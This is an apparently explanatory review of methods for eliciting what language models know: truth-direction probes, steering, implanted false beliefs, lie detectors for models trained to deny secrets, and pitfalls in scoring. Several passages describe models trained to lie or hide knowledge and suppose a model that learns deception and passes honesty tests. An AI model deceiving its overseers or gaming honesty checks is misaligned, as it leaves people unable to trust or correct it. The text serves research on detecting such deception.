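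A direction for caution could also make answers more truthful. Li and colleagues found that a stronger shift made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", the models declined to answer 18–44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied, but only 2–5 points more often where they had repeated the same wrong answer. Steering rarely replaced a wrong answer with a right one, even when the model had given the right one in another attempt.

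A large shift can also change the answer through a path the model does not normally use. The difference-in-means shift in Li and colleagues' table moved each chosen head's output by 20 standard deviations, far beyond its usual range. A later part of the network that reacts only to extreme values would respond to this shift, even if it never responds to ordinary text.

Researchers use controls to check whether shifting a model's activations along a direction has a specific effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies a direction for the language a model writes in, repeats each shift with random vectors of the same length to catch effects that any disturbance of that size would cause. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the effect on the right answer with the effect on random words. For example, if moving towards "true" instead of "false" raises the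 log-probability of the right answer by 0.6 and that of random words by 0.5, only 0.1 of the effect is specific to the answer. Neither check rules out that a direction produces the right answer through a path the model doesn't normally use.

Removing the direction avoids the problem of extreme values. "Steering the Language Axis" replaces the activations h with

h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where d is the direction, with length one, and μ is the average activation. This sets every text to the average along d and leaves everything else as it was. If the model's judgements get worse, it was probably relying on the direction. If they don't, it may have a spare copy elsewhere. Ying and colleagues found five directions at right angles to one another that all classified many kinds of truth well, so spare copies are a realistic possibility.

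### Following the shift into inferences and plans

A better test is to look at what the model does next. If a shift changes whether the model represents a statement as true, it should also change what the model infers from that statement and how the model acts on it.

Suppose a model reads that an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, and a researcher shifts this statement from false to true. The direction might represent any of three things, which would ideally have different effects:

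| What the direction represents | Answer about the bridge | Forecast of whether drivers will trust it | Planned route for the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer the model is about to give | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| What most people believe | May change | Changes | Stays the same |
| The model's own judgement | Changes | May change | Changes |

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether changing a model's representation of some facts affects how true a related conclusion scores on a probe. They gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model facts such as "December is during the winter for New York", followed by a conclusion that the facts supported or contradicted. They shifted only the representations of the facts along the truth direction, then applied the probe to the conclusion. Shifting the facts towards "false"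 lowered the probe's truth score for supported conclusions, by about ten percentage points at most, and raised it for contradicted conclusions.

The opposite effect on contradicted conclusions indicates that the shift did not simply spread from one sentence to the next, since that would have moved both kinds of conclusion the same way. Schouten and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent reflection, their variant of CCS, which looks for a direction along which the two texts in a pair are mirror images. This direction had a larger effect than the one from logistic regression, so a direction found without labels can play a part in a model's inferences.

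However, the researchers measured the effect on the conclusions along the same direction they had shifted, not in anything the model wrote. Irrelevant text also affected the probes. For those trained without any preceding facts, an unrelated sentence or random characters often changed the probe's reading of the conclusion about as much as a relevant fact did.

Research on implanting false beliefs provides ways to test behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 70-billion-parameter Llama model believe 24 false claims, one at a time. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether its answers relied on the false temperature.

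Targeted edits to the weights mostly failed these tests, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a claim but not a coherent belief. Fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents usually succeeded, except with claims that contradict basic knowledge. Stating the claim in a prompt also worked on indirect questions, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. A model can therefore reason from a claim it only assumes to be true, so a test of inferences should also include challenges.

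*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. After being fine-tuned to rely on facts marked in its prompt, the model reasoned from most kinds of these facts nearly as often as a model trained on each fact separately. It did worse on questions that assumed the fact was false.

A researcher could combine the two lines of work by shifting the model's representation of "cakes bake at 450°F" along a CCS direction and checking what temperature the oven code uses, but none of these studies did.

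### Combining unsupervised search with interpretability

Unsupervised search finds directions that look like truth but doesn't show which one the model relies on. Interpretability research, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, could help identify it. The search would supply a short list of directions, and researchers would intervene on each one to rule out those that don't affect the model's inferences and plans.

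Researchers need to know fewer answers for this test than for choosing a direction with labels. To test the bridge direction, a researcher has to know that a lorry driver should avoid a weak bridge, but doesn't have to know whether this bridge is weak. People can often work out what would follow from a claim even when they can't tell whether it is true, so the test could apply to some questions that nobody can label.

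There is also a reason to expect a truth direction to drive what the model does. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts, then learned to separate true from false along a simple direction, which improved its predictions of what came next. If large models learn about truth in the same way, they have a truth direction because they use it to predict text. Burns made this argument in 2022, and the one-layer result shows that this can happen, at least in a simple setting.

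A CCS direction may first need adjusting, because a direction that classifies well may steer badly. Sadeghi and Becker point out that multiplying a classifier's weights by the covariance of the activations, which describes how they vary together, gives the pattern the classifier detects. In the Europe example, this turns (1, −1) back into (1, 0). Computing the covariance requires no labels. The recovered pattern is exact only for one kind of supervised classifier, so researchers would need to check how well the method works for CCS.

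Critics of the combination can point to the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found. It was accurate on every kind of truth they tried, but steering with it pushed the model the wrong way, so a filter based on steering would have discarded it. They think such directions could still be useful for monitoring, and they deliberately define a truth direction by what it encodes, whether or not the model uses it. That definition is reasonable for someone who wants a lie detector and can test it on known lies, but it is less reassuring for questions nobody can check, because nothing would show whether an unused direction had stopped tracking the truth.

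A filter can also favour the wrong directions. *COMPASS* (2026) argues that attention heads chosen because a probe can predict correctness from them may have no effect on the output, or the opposite effect. It instead selects heads by how strongly they push the model towards a target output, which improved short mathematics answers in three models. But selecting directions this way would favour those that represent what the model is about to say. In Galeone and colleagues' experiments too, the only directions that worked came from the model's output vocabulary. A filter meant to find knowledge would have to measure a direction's effect on the model's later inferences and ignore its effect on the immediate answer.

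The hardest objection is that even the test of plans may not show whether the direction represents the model's own judgement or a simulated expert's. If a model plans the lorry's route by predicting what a good engineer would do, changing its representation of the engineer's opinion will change the route. To tell the two apart, researchers would again need a case where the model knows something the engineer doesn't, and the model would also have to act on that knowledge.

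## What results would show that elicitation works

Cases where a model knows something experts don't are hard to find, so most elicitation experiments rely on weaker evidence. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a benchmark | The method found nothing related to the answers | The format of the prompt or a cue in the data may explain the score |
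| Higher accuracy than simple baselines | Any cheap method would have done as well | The method may have found a prominent feature that happens to match the truth |
| Stable answers when researchers plant a distraction | The method follows whatever stands out most | The data may contain distractions that nobody noticed |
| Right answers where the model's output is wrong | The method copies the output | It may track a simulated character who is better informed |
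| Right answers on questions harder than any labelled ones | It relies on cues found only in easy questions | It may track expert opinion |
| Answers that experts doubted and later events confirmed | It tracks expert opinion | It may fail on questions that nothing ever settles |

A method can pass one of the later tests and fail an earlier one. For example, a probe that always contradicted the model's output would be right whenever the output was wrong, but it would also contradict every correct output.

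The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* describes a common finding, in which a model's outputs are about 70% accurate and a probe on its activations reaches 75%. This gap alone doesn't show that the model knows the truth but outputs something false on 5% of questions. Out of 100 questions, the probe might correct five of the output's mistakes and make no new ones, or it might correct 18 and make 13 new ones. The second pattern would look more like two noisy readings of questions the model is unsure about. Researchers have to compare the answers question by question to tell these patterns apart.

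Questions whose answers are confirmed later need similar care. If researchers wait for the results and then pick out the questions that experts got wrong, any method that tends to disagree with experts will do well. They should instead record the method's answers in advance and count every question on which it disagreed with the experts. If the method is right on 30 of 50 such questions, coin flips would do at least that well about 10% of the time. If it is right on 35, they would do so 0.3% of the time. The main papers on CCS and ICM include no questions of this kind.

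### What each goal requires

Showing that a method gives **better answers** requires the least evidence. The method has to be more accurate than simple baselines on data similar to what it will be used on, including any distracting features and uneven mix of answers.

To show that a method reads a model's unstated beliefs, researchers need to test it on a model whose beliefs they know from another source. The method must report those beliefs even when the model's output contradicts them, and even when the beliefs are false.

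Showing that a model lied requires evidence that it believed one thing and said another, so a lie detector must not flag honest mistakes. False alarms matter a great deal if lies are rare. If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies but also flags 5% of honest statements, fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct. An AUROC measured on equal numbers of lies and honest statements doesn't reveal this problem.

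### How scoring can flatter a method

Choosing a probe's sign (which end of its direction means "true") by its score on the test questions helps even a classifier that guesses. On 100 questions it will get 50 right on average, but a typical run will miss that figure by about four. If researchers may reverse all the answers whenever the score is below 50, a run with 46 right becomes a run with 54 right. With X as the number of right answers before any reversal, the expected score is

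0.5 + E|X − 50| / 100 ≈ 0.54

With 1,000 questions, the expected score is only about 51.3%, so this problem is worst on small test sets.

Choosing the best layer inflates accuracy further. If a model has 32 layers and the probe on each one gives random, independent answers, the best probe will score about 62% on 100 questions after the choice of sign. The real effect would be smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations. But researchers may also choose among prompts, random starting points and training settings. Farquhar and colleagues argue that with this much freedom, people can easily convince themselves they have found a model's knowledge when they have found something else.

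Choosing the sign can also hide a complete failure. In the experiment where Alice gave wrong answers about companies, a probe that matched her answers would get every company question wrong. If the sign were chosen to maximize accuracy on those questions alone, every answer would be flipped and the probe would appear perfect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore chose the sign using only the other topics.

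Researchers need only a few labelled questions from outside the test set to choose a probe's sign fairly. With 11 questions, they will choose the correct sign for a 70%-accurate probe about 92% of the time. They can also use such questions to fix the layer and prompt in advance, though this takes more labels.

How much a method appears to improve accuracy also depends on the baseline. On the task of guessing which blogger was a man, Wen and colleagues reported accuracy of about 65% zero-shot and about 80% with many golden examples in the prompt. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated these measurements, they got about 75% and 78%. They were not sure why, though differences in the prompt may have contributed. The gap that an unsupervised method could close shrank from about 15 points to about 3. A method with 77% accuracy would improve on the original zero-shot baseline by about 12 points,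 but on the new one by only about 2.

### Checks for planted and accidental features

Farquhar and colleagues offer sanity checks for future methods, based on their experiments with Alice and with "Banana" and "Shed". The basic check is to add a feature to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, then measure how well the method predicts both the truth and that feature. A method with 50% accuracy on the truth may have found nothing, but if it also predicts the added word with 100% accuracy, it has plainly found the wrong thing.

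They also compare each method with a probe that has random weights, as a floor, and a supervised probe, as a ceiling. If both the method and the supervised probe fail, the model may not have computed the answer.

Researchers should look at individual runs as well as averages. In the "Banana" experiment, some CCS probes followed the added words perfectly and others did not, which an average would have hidden.

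Another check is whether a new method does anything different from an old one. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, because both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If two methods with that accuracy agree on 90%, they are probably using much the same feature, as CCS and PCA seem to.

Accuracy can also stay high while a distraction gains influence. When Alice refused to say "company", PCA and k-means still classified most texts correctly. But a plot of the activations showed four clusters, which a method could have divided by topic or by Alice's answers.

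A method that passes all these checks may still have found somebody else's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues ask for evidence that a feature is specific to the model's own knowledge. They say they would be much more optimistic if someone proposed a loss whose logic gave strong reason to expect it to identify that knowledge, or an objective way to tell whether the features found by a search included it. They call the lack of such a test one of their main disagreements with Burns and colleagues.

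### Four standards for belief

Researchers also need to decide what would count as a belief. Economists can learn what people believe by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking inside the model instead and judging a candidate representation by four standards, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

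- **Accuracy:** the representation should usually be right on questions whose answers the model would be expected to know.
- **Coherence:** it should obey the rules of logic or probability, work for statements joined by "and" or "or", and give the same reading when someone rewords a statement.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it should work across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

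None of these is enough alone. Accuracy can only be measured on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. Herrmann and Levinstein tested supervised probes by Azaria and Mitchell, which were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

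Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. But coherence is a weak test because, as critics of CCS found, too many things other than the model's knowledge are also coherent.

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for every subject, but then people could not read its beliefs on a new one. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that the truth direction can differ between plain and negated statements about cities.

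They illustrate use with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it might choose the newspaper. But the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but would behave quite differently.

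The next table applies the standards to a CCS probe and to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on ICM's labels for common misconceptions. The evidence on CCS comes from several language models.

| Standard | CCS probe | Model fine-tuned with ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% on average in the original tests | 91%, though the consistency rule gave away some answers |
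| Coherence | Trained to give opposite answers to "Yes" and "No", but unreliable when negation appears in the sentence itself | The rules removed contradictions from the training labels; the score doesn't show whether the trained model contradicts itself |
| Uniformity | Often carries over between datasets, but can switch to a planted feature | Trained for a single task, so its score provides little evidence about other subjects |
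| Use | Steering changed true-or-false answers in Llama 2, with no test of plans | Its answers are already outputs; researchers would have to check whether it also acts on them |

The standards fit the probe better because Herrmann and Levinstein wrote them for internal representations. They doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. For the fine-tuned model, a fair version of the use test would check whether it rejects a misconception when asked but relies on it when writing a plan. If it does, fine-tuning has changed its answers without making them a guide to its beliefs, though that would matter little to someone who only wanted the answers.

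### Models whose knowledge researchers put there

There is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have particular knowledge and then testing whether a method recovers it.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models trained to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. A second language model, acting as an auditor, tries to guess the secret using various techniques. In all three settings, the most effective techniques were based on prefilling, in which the researchers write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue. Two techniques that use the model's internals also raised the auditor's success rate consistently, but by less. One was the logit lens, which translates activations partway through the network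 into the words they would predict. The other used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Cywiński and colleagues had used the same two tools to recover a secret word.

Prefilling needs no labels or access to activations, so it is a natural baseline for any method meant to uncover what a model is hiding. The results don't show how well CCS or ICM would do, and these models would be poorly suited to testing either. If a model's only secret is that the user is female, the right answer to "Is the user female?" is always "Yes", so CCS lacks the contrast it needs. A proper test requires many hidden facts in the same model, some with the answer "Yes" and some with the answer "No".

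Implanted false facts are useful because they make a model's beliefs differ from the truth. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, a method that reports 350°F has given the better answer but has failed to read the model's belief. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents would allow this test, but each model learned only one false claim. Also, if the documents portray people who accept the claim, a method that tracks what people believe will report 450°F too.

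Models trained to lie are the most direct test for a lie detector, but they may not resemble models that deceive on their own. Brief fine-tuning may add a narrow habit of denial while leaving the model's knowledge intact and easy to find. A model that became deceptive during long training might represent the truth in a way that is harder to detect, especially if developers had also rewarded it for passing their honesty tests. Results on models trained to lie could therefore overstate how well a detector works. They could also understate it if the training made the model believe its denial, because the detector would then have no lie to find.

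How researchers get a model to lie seems to affect how well detectors work. The detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. If results don't carry over between two artificial kinds of lying, they may not carry over to lying that arises by itself. The censored Qwen models are a somewhat more natural case, since their developer trained them for its own purposes. Success on several kinds of lying model would be better evidence than a high score on one, but it would still leave some doubt about models that learn to deceive on their own.

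### When nothing shows that a method has failed

Canavan and colleagues scored their methods against correct answers, which they noted would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability. Almost every result in the field relies on such answers. Without them, a method can fail on the questions people most want answered with no sign that it has failed.

The training score can't replace labels as a test of elicitation, because a CCS probe can have a low loss and still be wrong. When an attempted reproduction of ICM scored below chance, the researchers could tell only because they had labels.

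However, some of the checks above still work without correct answers. If a researcher adds a random opinion to each question and the method's answers follow it, something is wrong. Claims that the model could not assess, such as the one about the number of stars, should get a probability near 50%. If separate runs of the same method give different answers to a hard question, at least one of them is wrong. These checks catch confusion and distraction, but a method that consistently reports the views of a well-informed character would pass them all.

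Christiano suggested checking whether a probe trained with labels gives consistent answers, and this would probably have caught some real failures. For example, a probe that stops working when a sentence contains "not" will often call both a statement and its negation true, which can be detected without a label.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of honest probes would pass, along with 80% of probes that track something else, and that a researcher initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely. A pass raises the chance that the probe is honest from 50% to only 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge had already warned that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent.

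Even a probe that fails a consistency check may be reporting the model's beliefs accurately, contradictions included. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model's beliefs would be fully consistent, because working out a coherent set of probabilities takes an enormous amount of computation. The check is also weaker evidence if the probe was trained to satisfy the same rule. CCS trains on pairs of opposite answers, so statements joined by "and" would be a more independent test.

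So Christiano's suggestion is worth following as an easy way to reject bad probes, but it cannot show that a probe is good, which someone relying on the method for unanswerable questions would need.

### An experiment with outcomes fixed in advance

A better test would use a model that holds many known facts, together with a group of experts who are often wrong about them. Researchers could build one as follows:

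1. Invent 400 yes-or-no claims about imaginary minerals, medicines and machines. Toss one coin to decide whether each claim is true and another to decide whether experts accept it. The experts will be wrong about roughly half the claims.
2. Fine-tune a base model on invented documents. Measurements and accident reports reveal the facts without stating them outright, while textbooks and surveys give the experts' opinions.
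3. Use half of the claims to train the model to answer direct questions as the experts would.
4. On the other half, give the model planning tasks that depend on the facts, such as storing a mineral that dissolves in water. Keep only the claims on which its plans follow the measurements.
5. Choose each method's prompt, layer and sign using ordinary facts about the real world. Then run it on the remaining claims without labels.
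6. Repeat everything with five separately trained models.

The score should count only the claims that the experts get wrong, which would number up to about 100 per model. A method that tracks expert opinion will score zero on these claims, even though it will score 95% on an ordinary benchmark where experts answer 95% of the questions correctly.

The planning tasks matter because the model might adopt the experts' opinions. If few claims remain after the fourth step, the training has failed and there is nothing to elicit. A supervised probe, trained on the facts behind the other half of the claims, would show whether a linear probe can read the facts from the activations at all. The experiment could not distinguish what the model believes from what a simulated reader would believe after seeing the same measurements, but it would distinguish both from expert opinion and from the model's stated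 answers.

The researchers would publish these criteria before running any method:

| Accuracy on claims that experts get wrong | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| At least 80% in four or more of the five models | Evidence for the method: it recovers facts that the model uses but doesn't state |
| 20% or less in four or more models, with the supervised probe above 80% | Evidence against it: the method reports expert opinion or the model's stated answer |
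| 40–60% in four or more models, with the supervised probe above 80% | Evidence against it: the facts are available, but the method has found something unrelated |
| Below 80%, with the supervised probe also below 80% | No verdict on unsupervised probes |
| Any other result | Mixed, and not to be reported as a success |

PCA, random directions and prefilling would go through the same procedure. If one of them also passed, elicitation would have worked, but a more complicated method would need to beat it by at least ten points to justify the added complexity. Any method that passed would then be tested again with a professor's random opinion added to each question, and with 99% of the claims false.
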